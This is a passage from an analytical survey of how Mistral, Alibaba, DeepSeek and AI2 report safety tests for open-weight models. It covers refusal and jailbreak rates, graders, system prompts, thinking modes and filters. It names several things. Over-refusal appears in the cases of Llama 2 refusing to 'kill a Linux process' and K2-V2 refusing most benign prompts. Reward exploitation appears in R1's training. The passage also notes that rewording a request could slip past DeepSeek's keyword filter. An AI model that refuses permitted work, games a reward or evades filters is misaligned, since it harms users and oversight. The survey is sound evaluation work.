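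The table also shows that Mistral's two best results come from different configurations. The paper's ranking of chat models lists Mistral 7B Instruct at 6.84, its score without a system prompt, ahead of Llama 2 13B Chat at 6.65. With the prompt that produced the perfect refusal record, Mistral's model scores 6.58, slightly behind Llama. The paper doesn't say what system prompt, if any, was used for Llama's score, so even this ranking is uncertain. But Mistral published enough for a reader to see that a deployer shouldn't expect 6.84 and a perfect refusal record at the same time.

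### What the Mistral 7B test omits

The biggest omission is the refusal rate without the prompt. Mistral measured answer quality with and without the prompt but reported safety only with it, so readers can't tell how much the prompt affected safety.

Röttger and colleagues filled part of this gap with their XSTest questions. Without a guardrail prompt, Mistral's model complied with most of the 200 unsafe questions, giving recipes for illegal drugs and detailed instructions for self-harm and violent assault. With the prompt, it refused far more of them but still complied fully with seven, in some cases giving instructions for theft or fraud. It also refused more of the safe questions, nearly all of which it had answered without the prompt.

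Without the optional prompt, the downloaded model therefore behaved in nearly the opposite way to what the 100% figure describes. Llama 2 had fully complied with none of the same questions, even without its system prompt, because Meta had trained caution into the weights instead of leaving most of it to the prompt, as Mistral did.

Seven failures in 200 is a rate of 3.5%. If the model had failed on Mistral's prompts at the same rate, it would have had about a 0.2% chance of declining all 175, so luck is a poor explanation for the perfect score. Mistral's prompts may have been easier, or its grader more lenient. The paper doesn't say who wrote the prompts, who judged the answers or what counts as "properly" declining. Even if the model did decline all 175, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

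Evidence on false refusals is limited to one example. Mistral asked its own model and Llama 2 13B Chat how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With their system prompts, Mistral's model answered correctly and Llama 2 refused, saying it would be unethical to harm a process. Both answered correctly once Mistral removed the system prompts. Mistral chose the example, and it provides little evidence of how often Mistral's prompt causes false refusals.

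The paper gives no temperature, top-p, limit on answer length or number of answers per prompt for the safety test. The ten runs it mentions were for MT-Bench, and Mistral's statement that it used its "own evaluation pipeline" refers to academic benchmarks such as maths and reading comprehension, so neither describes the safety test.

### Mistral's later releases

Mistral's newer documentation is spread over more places. For Large 3, released in December 2025, the page *Mistral Large 3.0* on Mistral AI's legal site offers documentation as a downloadable archive, which a reader should open before grading a Large 3 setting "absent". The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no technical paper for the model. It describes the model card as mainly about how to run the model, but that description needs checking because the Index's link leads to a card from another company, MiniMax.

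Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) presents Small 4 as one model that can act as a fast chat assistant or a reasoning system, depending on how much reasoning effort the user selects. The reasoning level therefore became part of the configuration, and a safety score for the model would mean little unless that setting is reported.

Mistral Large 4 does have a published safety score, but it comes from Mistral and covers only one kind of harm. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports Mistral's claim that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which Mistral calls the highest rate measured for an open model. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026, according to Mistral AI's release notes, and released the weights with a model card on 29 October.

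It is also important to establish which version of Large 4 Mistral tested, since there were several:

- The preview was unfinished. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, named after the model's nickname, quotes Mistral saying that the reinforcement learning behind the preview was "still in flight". The weights released three weeks later may therefore differ from the preview.
- Security partners tested a looser version. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that they worked with the same model but with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities.
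- Selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant, and there is a compressed version for Nvidia's newest chips.

The reduced moderation matters most for people who download the weights. If Mistral could loosen it without changing the model, at least some of it is probably outside the weights, in a filter or a system prompt. A refusal rate measured with that moderation in place would describe the whole system, and the downloaded model could refuse less often. If Mistral trained the refusals into the released weights, the 96.6% may also apply to the downloaded model.

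The refusal rate also depends on which requests count as malicious. Mistral advertises that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, 40 exercises from hacking contests, and says that leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the exercises. Mistral's safeguards are supposed to separate defensive from offensive security work, so a model could solve the exercises and still refuse nearly all requests it judged malicious. But the same technique can serve either purpose, so the model has to infer which one applies from the wording of the request and the system prompt. A deployer whose system prompt describes every user as a security professional could well see a lower refusal rate.

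Few outsiders will be able to check, because Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and every example in its card uses eight graphics processors, whereas Mistral 7B could run on one.

### Qwen2's multilingual safety test

Alibaba develops Qwen, the most downloaded open-weight model family in the world according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba's safety reporting therefore affects many deployers.

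*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how often the largest Qwen2 chat model, GPT-4 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B gave harmful answers. Alibaba collected prompts that tend to work as jailbreaks and tested whether each model would reject them.

| Type of request | Qwen2 72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
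| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |

Publishing separate rates is useful because an average over the four categories would hide that Qwen2 answered almost a quarter of the pornography prompts harmfully but none of the prompts about illegal behaviour.

Alibaba concludes that Qwen2 is safer than GPT-4 and much safer than Mixtral. The claim about Mixtral is easier to believe because the gaps are large enough to establish with far fewer prompts. If the answers were independent, about 130 prompts per category would establish every gap between Qwen2 and Mixtral at the 95% confidence level. Establishing the gaps with GPT-4 would take roughly 2,200 fraud prompts, 2,700 privacy prompts and 26,000 pornography prompts, or somewhat fewer if both models received the same prompts. Alibaba doesn't say how many prompts it used, so the lead over GPT-4 could be due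 to chance.

Alibaba also doesn't name the languages used in the safety test, although it calls the test multilingual. The preceding section of the report describes human ratings of answers in ten languages, with one professional annotator for each, but Alibaba doesn't say whether the safety test used the same languages or annotators. The choice of language can greatly affect the results. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), an outside test, a small Qwen2.5 chat model scored 83% for safety on privacy prompts in German and 96% in French.

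The report also does not identify the grader. This matters most for pornography, which Alibaba says even people find hard to judge. A stricter or looser grader could change those rates by more than the 0.7 points that separate Qwen2 from GPT-4.

Alibaba does not report the system prompt or sampling settings for any of the three models. The system prompt could change the conclusion about Mixtral. Mistral left safety in Mistral 7B largely to an optional prompt, and adding a guardrail prompt changed that model from complying with most of the XSTest questions to refusing nearly all of them. If Mixtral depended on a prompt in the same way and Alibaba ran it without one, much of Mixtral's deficit would come from the configuration.

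The safety table doesn't give the version of GPT-4, although the table of human ratings lists a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024 and a GPT-4o model from May 2024 separately. GPT-4 is also hosted, so its answers may have passed through filters that the downloaded models lacked.

Alibaba does not report false refusals alongside these rates, even though it treats a rejection as the safe response. The report also mentions red-teaming exercises among its safety measures, but the safety section describes only this one test. The jailbreak prompts may have come from those exercises, or Alibaba may have chosen not to publish the red-teaming results.

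### Missing settings and missing scores

Alibaba released Qwen2 in five sizes, but its safety table covers only the largest, the 72B model. The report gives a safety score for that model but omits most of the settings used in the test. It gives no safety scores for the other four models.

If a score is published without one of its settings, an outsider can run the model under several plausible configurations and see which come close to that score. Without a published score, the outsider has no figure to match and no configuration to recover, and can only design a new test.

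Filling the gap with a score from a larger model in the same family is risky. In the later Qwen3 family, Latif and colleagues found the smallest model far less safe than the 8B model. If Qwen2 followed a similar pattern, the 72B model's rates would make the two smallest models look much safer than they were. Alibaba designed those two models for phones, earphones and smart glasses.

Treating a missing score and a poorly described one as the same failure would also make comparisons between developers unfair. If a reader ranked developers by the number of settings marked "absent", a developer that published one poorly described score would have many, while a developer that published no score would have none and look more transparent. The reader should therefore first record whether a score exists, and grade the settings only if it does.

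A developer that reports no score may still have run the test. Google, for instance, measured Gemma 3's violation rate but published only a description of it.

When Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, it published a large table comparing the model with five others. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5* lists the table's nine categories, which include knowledge, reasoning, multilingualism and coding, but not safety. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 without any benchmark results, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. A launch announcement isn't a full model card, so a reader would have to check the card before concluding that Alibaba published no safety score. The card may say little about safety, though, since the Qwen cards that Chae and colleagues examined contained few safety terms.

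### Thinking modes and classifiers

For Qwen3, Alibaba recommends sampling values and lets users switch thinking on or off. Neither fact identifies the configuration behind a safety score.

The outside comparisons of Qwen3 found that turning reasoning on usually raised the rate of unsafe answers, by as much as 11 points. If a Qwen3 safety score is reported without the mode, a deployer can't tell whether it applies to the setting they plan to use. Readers need the mode stated beside the safety result, because a developer can easily run maths tests with thinking on and safety tests with it off.

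Qwen3Guard is Alibaba's safety classifier, so its test scores measure how well it labels requests and answers, not how often a Qwen3 chat model complies with harmful requests. The classifier can score high even if the chat model has a high violation rate, and a deployer who downloads only the chat model gets no benefit from the classifier. The same applies to Shieldstral, a small open-weight safety classifier that Mistral AI announced in August 2026.

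The two kinds of score are easy to confuse in the *Mistral 7B* paper because the same model was both the chat model and the classifier. Mistral wrote a second prompt that asked Mistral 7B Instruct to label text as acceptable or as one of several kinds of harm. On a balanced set of adversarial and ordinary prompts, the model had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, with "acceptable" as the positive label.

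Recall here means the model passed 95.6% of the acceptable prompts and wrongly flagged the other 4.4%. Precision means 99.4% of the prompts it passed were acceptable. In a set with equal numbers of acceptable and adversarial prompts, about 0.6% of the adversarial ones get through. This figure measures labelling mistakes and isn't a violation rate, because the model was only classifying the prompts. With no guardrail prompt, it answered most of the unsafe XSTest questions.

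### Safeguards for the open Qwen4 model

Alibaba split the Qwen4 family into closed and open models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the weights of the flagship, Qwen4-Max, remain closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba introduced upgraded security measures in Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents raised concerns about the cyber risks of open-weight models.

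Alibaba then released the weights of a smaller model in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Going by the naming convention Alibaba has used since Qwen2, the model has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token. It is designed to run on the user's own hardware.

Qwen4-35B-A3B may not have the upgraded measures, since the weights don't include the filters and monitoring around a hosted model. Even measures that Alibaba trained into Qwen4-Max might not work equally well in a model with a small fraction of its 2.4 trillion parameters. If Alibaba ran a safety test only on Qwen4-Max, the result for Qwen4-35B-A3B is missing.

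### Disclosure grades for Mistral and Alibaba

The first table records which releases have a safety score to trace.

| Release | Published safety score | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 175 of 175 unsafe prompts declined | Settings, graded below |
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6% of malicious cyber requests refused | The card, for the version tested, the moderation and the system prompt |
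| Qwen2 72B | Harmful-answer rates in four categories | Settings, graded below |
| Other Qwen2 sizes | None in the technical report | The model cards, for any score |
| Qwen3.5 | None among the launch table's categories | The model card, for any score |

The second table grades the settings for the two scores that have an accompanying technical paper. "Open" means that the paper gives no applicable value and the model card, code and released files still need checking.

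| Setting | Mistral 7B Instruct | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Stated for the test | Open |
| Languages | Open | Open; more than one, but none named |
| Grader | Open | Open |
| Temperature and top-p | Open | Open |
| Cap on answer length | Open | Open |
| Answers per prompt | Open; the ten runs were for MT-Bench | Open |
| Chat template | Open; look in the released files | Open; look in the released files |
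| Filters | Open; the paper presents the model's self-labelling as a separate feature | Open |
| Harness | Open; the "own evaluation pipeline" was for academic benchmarks | Open |

Mistral's single top grade matters more than the count suggests because it is for disclosing the system prompt. Adding that prompt took the model from complying with most unsafe questions to refusing nearly all of them, and temperature is unlikely to have affected the overall rate nearly as much. Omitting the grader is more worrying than omitting the temperature, since a lenient grader could have produced the perfect score. Qwen2's table contains far more results, but without the system prompts, a deployer can't tell how much of the gap with Mixtral comes from the models themselves.

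## DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 as open weights in January 2025 and published detailed safety results for it eight months later. It reports results for the main tests both with and without a filter that it runs on its own service but doesn't include with the weights. R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks 4.3% of the time with the filter and 85.9% of the time without it.

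The January release came with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose abstract covers reasoning ability, poor readability and language mixing, but not safety. DeepSeek recommended temperature values to users and advised against adding a system prompt.

That September, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement contains a safety report of about a dozen pages. The report covers R1 and V3, a chat model from December 2024 that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

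### How the filter works

DeepSeek calls the filter a risk control system. It has two steps:

1. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If nothing matches, the check ends there.
2. If a keyword matches, the software puts the message and R1's answer into a review prompt and sends it to V3. V3 compares the answer with 11 safety standards and lists any it violates. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

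The question about breaking into a neighbour's house would reach V3 only if the keyword list contained a phrase such as "break into". A user who asked how to get inside while the neighbour was away might not trigger the review. DeepSeek wrote its own test questions to cover known risks, so they may match the keywords more often than real users' messages do. If so, DeepSeek's results overstate the protection the review provides.

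The supplement includes the full review prompt but not the keyword list. Some of the standards go well beyond what most developers would call harm, forbidding predictions of stock market crashes within six months, instructions for bypassing network restrictions, and anything that conflicts with "local policies". DeepSeek recommends that deployers build a similar system and adapt the standards to their needs.

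A deployer can copy the prompt and run V3 as the reviewer, since its weights are public, though V3 is a large model with 671 billion parameters. Without the keyword list, the simplest substitute is to send every exchange for review. This uses more compute and checks more answers than DeepSeek's system, so DeepSeek's figures wouldn't exactly apply.

### Results with and without the filter

DeepSeek's main test has 1,120 questions. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 topics, such as gambling, privacy and academic ethics, and then translated all 560 into English. GPT-4o labelled each answer unsafe, safe or rejected. A safe answer had to respond to the question and warn about the risks, while a rejection was a plain refusal by the model or the filter.

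For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. It also translated the questions into 50 more languages, but used only a sample of the questions for the less common languages.

| R1's result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Main test: rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Jailbreaks: unsafe | 85.9% | 4.3% |
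| Jailbreaks: rejected | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| 50 languages: safety score (higher is better) | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The right-hand column applies to people who use DeepSeek's own service. The left-hand column applies to anyone who downloads the weights, and to customers of another company that hosts R1 unless that company has added its own filter.

On jailbreaks, R1's violation rate without the filter is 20 times its rate with the filter, a much larger difference than Meta found when it added Llama Guard to Llama 3. DeepSeek also reports the rates themselves, while Meta gave only relative changes in its text. DeepSeek describes R1 without the filter as "relatively unsafe".

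The filter also removes some acceptable answers. On the main test, it raised rejections by 21.7 percentage points but cut unsafe answers by only 16.7 points. If R1 gave the same answers in both conditions, the other 5 points were answers that GPT-4o had judged safe, which is nearly a quarter of the extra rejections. Every question in the test involves a risky topic, so the results don't show how often the filter interferes with ordinary requests.

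DeepSeek's summary of the main test could mislead someone who downloads the weights. It says R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. In this category, 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter, compared with 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model tested.

### Comparisons with other models

| Model | Main test: unsafe | Jailbreaks: unsafe | Jailbreaks: rejected |
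|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

DeepSeek says the figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use. R1 with its filter is therefore the fair comparison for Claude, o1 and GPT-4o.

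It is less clear whether DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5 72B with a filter, because Qwen is an open-weight model. DeepSeek's general statement implies that it did, but the jailbreak section groups Qwen with DeepSeek's own models as lacking a filter when run locally. If DeepSeek tested Qwen without a filter, a deployer choosing between the two downloads should compare Qwen's 29.7% on jailbreaks with R1's unfiltered 85.9%, not R1's filtered 4.3%.

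On its own, V3 gave unsafe responses to 36.4% of the jailbreaks, less than half R1's rate, although DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Reasoning may be part of the cause, as it was for Qwen3, but DeepSeek also trained the two models differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### The 50-language score

The multilingual test gives 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. A model that rejected every question would therefore score 80%, more than R1, V3 or GPT-4o scored without DeepSeek's filter.

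Under the same rule, R1 scores about 74% on the main test without the filter and 86% with it, almost exactly its averages across the 50 languages. On average, R1 therefore seems about as safe in those languages as in Chinese and English. Its unfiltered scores for single languages range from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu. V3's score, however, falls from about 81% on the main test to 75.3% across the 50 languages.

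### The public benchmarks

DeepSeek also reports scores on six public safety benchmarks. R1 averages 95.0% with the filter, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, and 85.9% without it, the lowest in the comparison.

Only one of the six scores differs between these two averages. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it.

Four of the five scores come from HELM, a public evaluation platform at Stanford, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether HELM's runs used the filter. If they didn't, the 95.0% average combines at least four unfiltered scores with a filtered one. If they did, the 85.9% average combines at least four filtered scores with an unfiltered one.

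The HarmBench results also depend heavily on the text given to the grader. DeepSeek lists a second version of R1 labelled "hide cot" (chain of thought), which apparently means that only the final answer was graded. Without the filter, that version scored 58.0%, 23 points more than R1 with its reasoning visible. On the other benchmarks, the two versions scored within about a point of each other.

DeepSeek trained R1 to keep its reasoning safe as well as its final answers. A later version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and says that DeepSeek judged the harmlessness of the reasoning and final answer together. But DeepSeek seems to have used rewards of this kind in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. It found that using them for more steps could teach the model to exploit the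 reward.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright-related prompts, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 35.0% is the share of safe answers, copyright requests would have to make up nearly two-thirds of the prompts to account for every failure, but the supplement lists copyright as only one of HarmBench's four areas.

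DeepSeek's HarmBench scores may not be comparable with those from other sources. DeepSeek replaced the benchmark's grader, a version of Llama 2 13B, with GPT-4o because it found the smaller model unreliable. It also counted every refusal by a filter as safe.

### Settings missing from the supplement

According to the supplement, DeepSeek used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to grade its own tests, and the model agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek gave GPT-4o different grading instructions for different topics, but the supplement doesn't include them.

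DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a cap of 32,768 tokens for its capability tests, and generated between 4 and 64 answers per question. These settings are easy to mistake for those of the safety tests because they appear in the same chapter as the safety report, but the set-up section lists the benchmarks it covers, and none of them is a safety test. The temperatures of 1 and 0.7 in the revised preprint are training settings.

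The safety report doesn't mention a system prompt. DeepSeek probably followed its own advice and tested without one, but this is a guess. The omission is especially noticeable because the supplement has 15 tables showing how DeepSeek set up capability benchmarks, with example prompts, and none for a safety benchmark.

For the HELM scores, readers can look beyond DeepSeek's documents to Stanford (2025), which has published the files from its run of R1 on XSTest. They include a run specification, which should contain the sampling settings, and a much larger file that probably holds the prompts and answers. The supplement gives only one score for XSTest, 95.3%, so these files may also be the only way to tell false refusals from unsafe answers.

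Neither column of results applies to the six distilled models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, which are the versions most people could run on their own hardware. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples generated with R1. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on them, the stage in which R1 received its safety rewards, and the supplement reports only their reasoning and coding scores.

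### What peer review changed

Peer review probably improved DeepSeek's disclosure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about training data and safety in response to the reviewers.

DeepSeek did some of this work after the January release. It copied the HELM scores in April 2025, and its comparisons include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February. DeepSeek may have run other safety tests before the release without publishing them.

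R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by the day the *Nature* paper appeared, according to *Scientific American*. Users who deployed it in the first eight months could not have learned from the preprint's abstract or the recommended settings about the 85.9% violation rate on jailbreaks that DeepSeek later measured.

Peer review also left gaps. A commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, introduced in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, faults the paper for limited safety evaluations and for being hard to reproduce. The complaint about limited evaluations seems harsh, given six public benchmarks and tests in more than 50 languages, but the one about reproducibility is fair, since nobody can repeat the in-house tests without the questions, grading instructions and sampling settings. Government and academic testers have had to re-test DeepSeek's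 models with their own set-ups.

More text doesn't always mean more disclosure, either. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the supplement's description of the training data but still gives DeepSeek zero for explaining how it acquired the data.

Fang Liang, a commentator quoted by Tech360, suggested that other Chinese companies might become more open about safety too, "as long as companies want to get their work published in world-leading journals". Peer review can therefore prompt disclosure only from companies that want to publish. A developer can release a model without submitting a paper, and its next model may come out before reviewers have finished assessing the previous one.

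### V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. Any safety result would be in its appendix on evaluation details.

DeepSeek (2026) also published a short model card for V4, which covers the architecture, licences and training data. It contains no safety results or test settings and doesn't mention a risk control system. In the row for an acceptable use policy, the card lists DeepSeek's terms of service for API customers and only the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence, for people who download the weights.

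The V4 card lists three reasoning modes: one without thinking, "Think High" and "Think Max". If DeepSeek publishes a safety score for V4, it should state the mode used in testing and which part of each output the grader received.

There are no published safety results for V4 to reproduce, although its technical report describes software that could make tests easier to repeat. The software produces bit-for-bit identical output from the same input, so testers could avoid the small variations that other models show at temperature 0.

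The general release followed in August. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model description, says the new version replaces the preview and is much better at agentic work, and supports this with a table of benchmark results for eight models. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* adds that the release includes a speculative-decoding module, which speeds up the model by drafting several tokens at a time for the main model to check. This module shouldn't normally affect safety, but the changes that improved agentic performance could, so safety test results for the preview might not apply to the August version.

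V4 Pro is meant for work with tools, so a deployer would want to know how well it resists prompt injection. Meta published prompt injection results for Muse Glimmer in the same month.

### Disclosure grades for DeepSeek

The first table shows where to find safety results for each release. "Open" means that a reader still has to check the documents in the last column.

| Release | Published safety results | What to check next |
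|---|---|---|
| First DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | Open | Its technical report |
| V3 | In the R1 supplement, with and without the filter | V3's own report |
| R1 | In the supplement, with and without the filter | Settings, graded below |
| R1 distilled models | None in the supplement | Their model cards |
| V3.2 | Open | Its technical report |
| V4 Pro | None in the April model card | The report's evaluation appendix and the card on Hugging Face |

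The grades below apply to R1's main test of 1,120 questions. As before, "Open" marks a setting that a reader still has to look for in the model card and released files.

| Setting | What a reader finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Results with and without it; the review prompt, but no keyword list | Stated for the test |
| Grader | GPT-4o, November 2024 version; no grading instructions | Stated for the test |
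| Languages | Chinese and English | Stated for the test |
| System prompt | Advice to users not to add one | Open |
| Temperature and top-p | 0.6 and 0.95, for capability tests | Open |
| Cap on answer length | 32,768 tokens, for capability tests | Open |
| Answers per prompt | 4 to 64, for capability tests | Open |
| Text shown to the grader | Two versions for the public benchmarks, neither tied to this test | Open |
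| Numerical precision | Nothing | Open |

V4 Pro has no published safety score, so it gets no grades for its settings. For R1, the most important setting that remains unclear is probably what text the grader, GPT-4o, was shown. If it saw the reasoning as well as the answer, the 25.2% figure might overstate how many unsafe answers users would see when a deployer hides the reasoning.

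## AI2's OLMo and Tülu releases

AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI) removes a model's reasoning from each answer before grading it, so readers of its OLMo 3 scores know what text the grader saw. DeepSeek left this unclear for R1's main test. AI2 also releases its test code, training data and intermediate versions of each model, so its safety scores are a good check on whether open code makes a test configuration clear.

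AI2 trains its OLMo models from scratch. Tülu is its recipe for turning a base model into a chat assistant. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, AI2 applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1. It then used version 3.1 of the recipe on the largest OLMo 2 model, according to its paper *OLMo 2*. OLMo 3 followed in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the six safety tests AI2 had used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and adds four new ones.

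### The six tests

The table follows the descriptions in the OLMo 3 paper.

| Test | Prompts | What they contain | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | Harmful requests, some involving copyright or an attached text | A harmless answer or a refusal, depending on the passage |
| Do-Anything-Now (DAN) | 300 | Harmful requests inside a well-known family of jailbreaks | A refusal |
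| TrustLLM JailbreakTrigger | 400 | 13 kinds of jailbreak | A refusal |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful, 250 benign | Elaborate jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble them | A refusal if harmful, an answer if benign |
| WildGuardTest | 749 | Adversarial prompts | A harmless answer |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe, 250 safe | Unsafe questions, and safe ones that sound unsafe | A refusal if unsafe, an answer if safe |

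The grader for all six is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that AI2 also developed. It can label whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal (Han, Rao and colleagues, *WildGuard*).

WildGuard's labels for harmful responses and refusals can give different results when a model neither refuses nor helps. For example, if a jailbreak asks how to break into a neighbour's house and the model replies with a vague paragraph about the history of locks, the answer passes when WildGuard is checking for harm but fails when it is checking for a refusal.

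Ettinger and colleagues contradict themselves about which label they used for HarmBench. They name the harm label when describing the test, but their description of XSTest implies that HarmBench used the refusal label, and their summary of the metrics also calls the HarmBench score "refusal accuracy". Only the code could show which label they used.

HarmBench is a complete test harness, with software that attacks a model, collects its answers and grades them. AI2 takes the prompts, adds any attached text to the request, and replaces the original grader with WildGuard. DeepSeek replaced the same grader with GPT-4o. Two developers can therefore both report a "HarmBench score" while sharing only the prompts.

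### What the average hides

AI2 summarises the tests in a single safety average, counting WildJailbreak as the mean of its harmful and benign parts. The averages below follow this rule and weight the six tests equally. The last row is a hypothetical model that refuses every request.

| Model | Average | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak: harmful refused | WildJailbreak: benign answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
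| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 87.6 | 75.2 | 94.9 | 69.1 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 70.7 | 23.4 | 75.4 | 39.0 | 98.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 68.8 | 20.2 | 73.5 | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 83.6 | 54.7 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 89.5 | 85.2 | 96.0 | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 88.5 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Refuses everything | 82.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

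A model that refused every request would have a safety average almost 12 points higher than OLMo 3 7B Think's, because only two of the benchmarks, WildJailbreak and XSTest, penalise needless refusals. K2-V2, a model from the LLM360 project, has a higher average than any of the Think models but refuses 94% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. Its XSTest score of 87.9, however, means it wrongly refused at most about a fifth of that benchmark's safe questions. A deployer could expect K2-V2 to handle ordinary questions reasonably well but to refuse almost anything that looks like a jailbreak.

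Models with opposite problems can get similar scores even on the combined WildJailbreak measure. In one experiment from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, a model trained only on harmful examples complied with 0.2% of the harmful test prompts but refused 54.4% of the benign ones. Another, trained only on plainly worded examples, complied with 57.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the benign ones. Their combined scores were 72.7 and 70.7.

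AI2 publishes each benchmark's score, so readers can see changes that don't show in the average. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the average fell only from 89.5 to 87.6 between the first stage of chat training and the last. By the last stage, the model was better at refusing direct harmful requests (its HarmBench score rose by 7 points) and less likely to refuse harmless ones (it answered 98% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, up from 88%), but it was easier to jailbreak (its DAN score fell by 15 points).

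### Thinking and Instruct models

OLMo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct version, which doesn't. AI2 ran the safety tests on both at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and averaged the results of three runs. The same appendix also lists, shortly before these, AI2's general settings for testing chat models. Those have the same top-p but a temperature of 0.6, which doesn't apply to the safety tests.

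AI2 says it moved away from OLMo 2's low temperatures because thinking models quickly degenerate at them. OLMo 3 was tested on the same safety suite as OLMo 2, but probably at a different temperature. The OLMo 2 results in the OLMo 3 paper are therefore the ones to compare against, not those AI2 first published. In that comparison, the 7B Instruct model's safety score fell slightly from 91.1 to 87.6, while the 32B model's rose from 84.2 to 89.5.

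The 7B Think model refused 23% of the DAN prompts and the 7B Instruct model refused 75%. AI2 trained the two on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Qwen3 provides a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run in either mode. In AI2's tests, the 8B Qwen3 model refused 81% of the DAN prompts with thinking off and 53% in what was presumably its thinking mode. The 32B model's refusal rate fell from 88% to 59%. These gaps are much larger than the 2 to 11 points in earlier comparisons of Qwen3's two modes. On HarmBench, the difference was almost zero for the 8B model and 10 points for the 32B model. Part of the DAN gap could come from the refusal label, since a response that plays along with a jailbreak but contains nothing harmful still counts as a failure.

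Latif and colleagues also found the Think version less safe than Instruct on two other sets of harmful requests, at every matching stage of training. The final 7B Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench prompts and 15.3% of AILuminate prompts, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for Instruct.

In preference training, the middle stage, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Latif and colleagues found that this stage made both versions less safe, but by AI2's average it made both slightly safer, with Think rising from 65.8 to 67.7 and Instruct from 89.5 to 90.0. A deployer choosing between AI2's intermediate versions could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

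Continuing the same training can also change a model's safety scores. In December 2025, AI2 released OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, made by resuming the reinforcement learning used for OLMo 3 Think 32B. The new version refused 72% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, up from 26%, but also refused more of the benign ones. A score for "OLMo 3 Think" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which version was tested.

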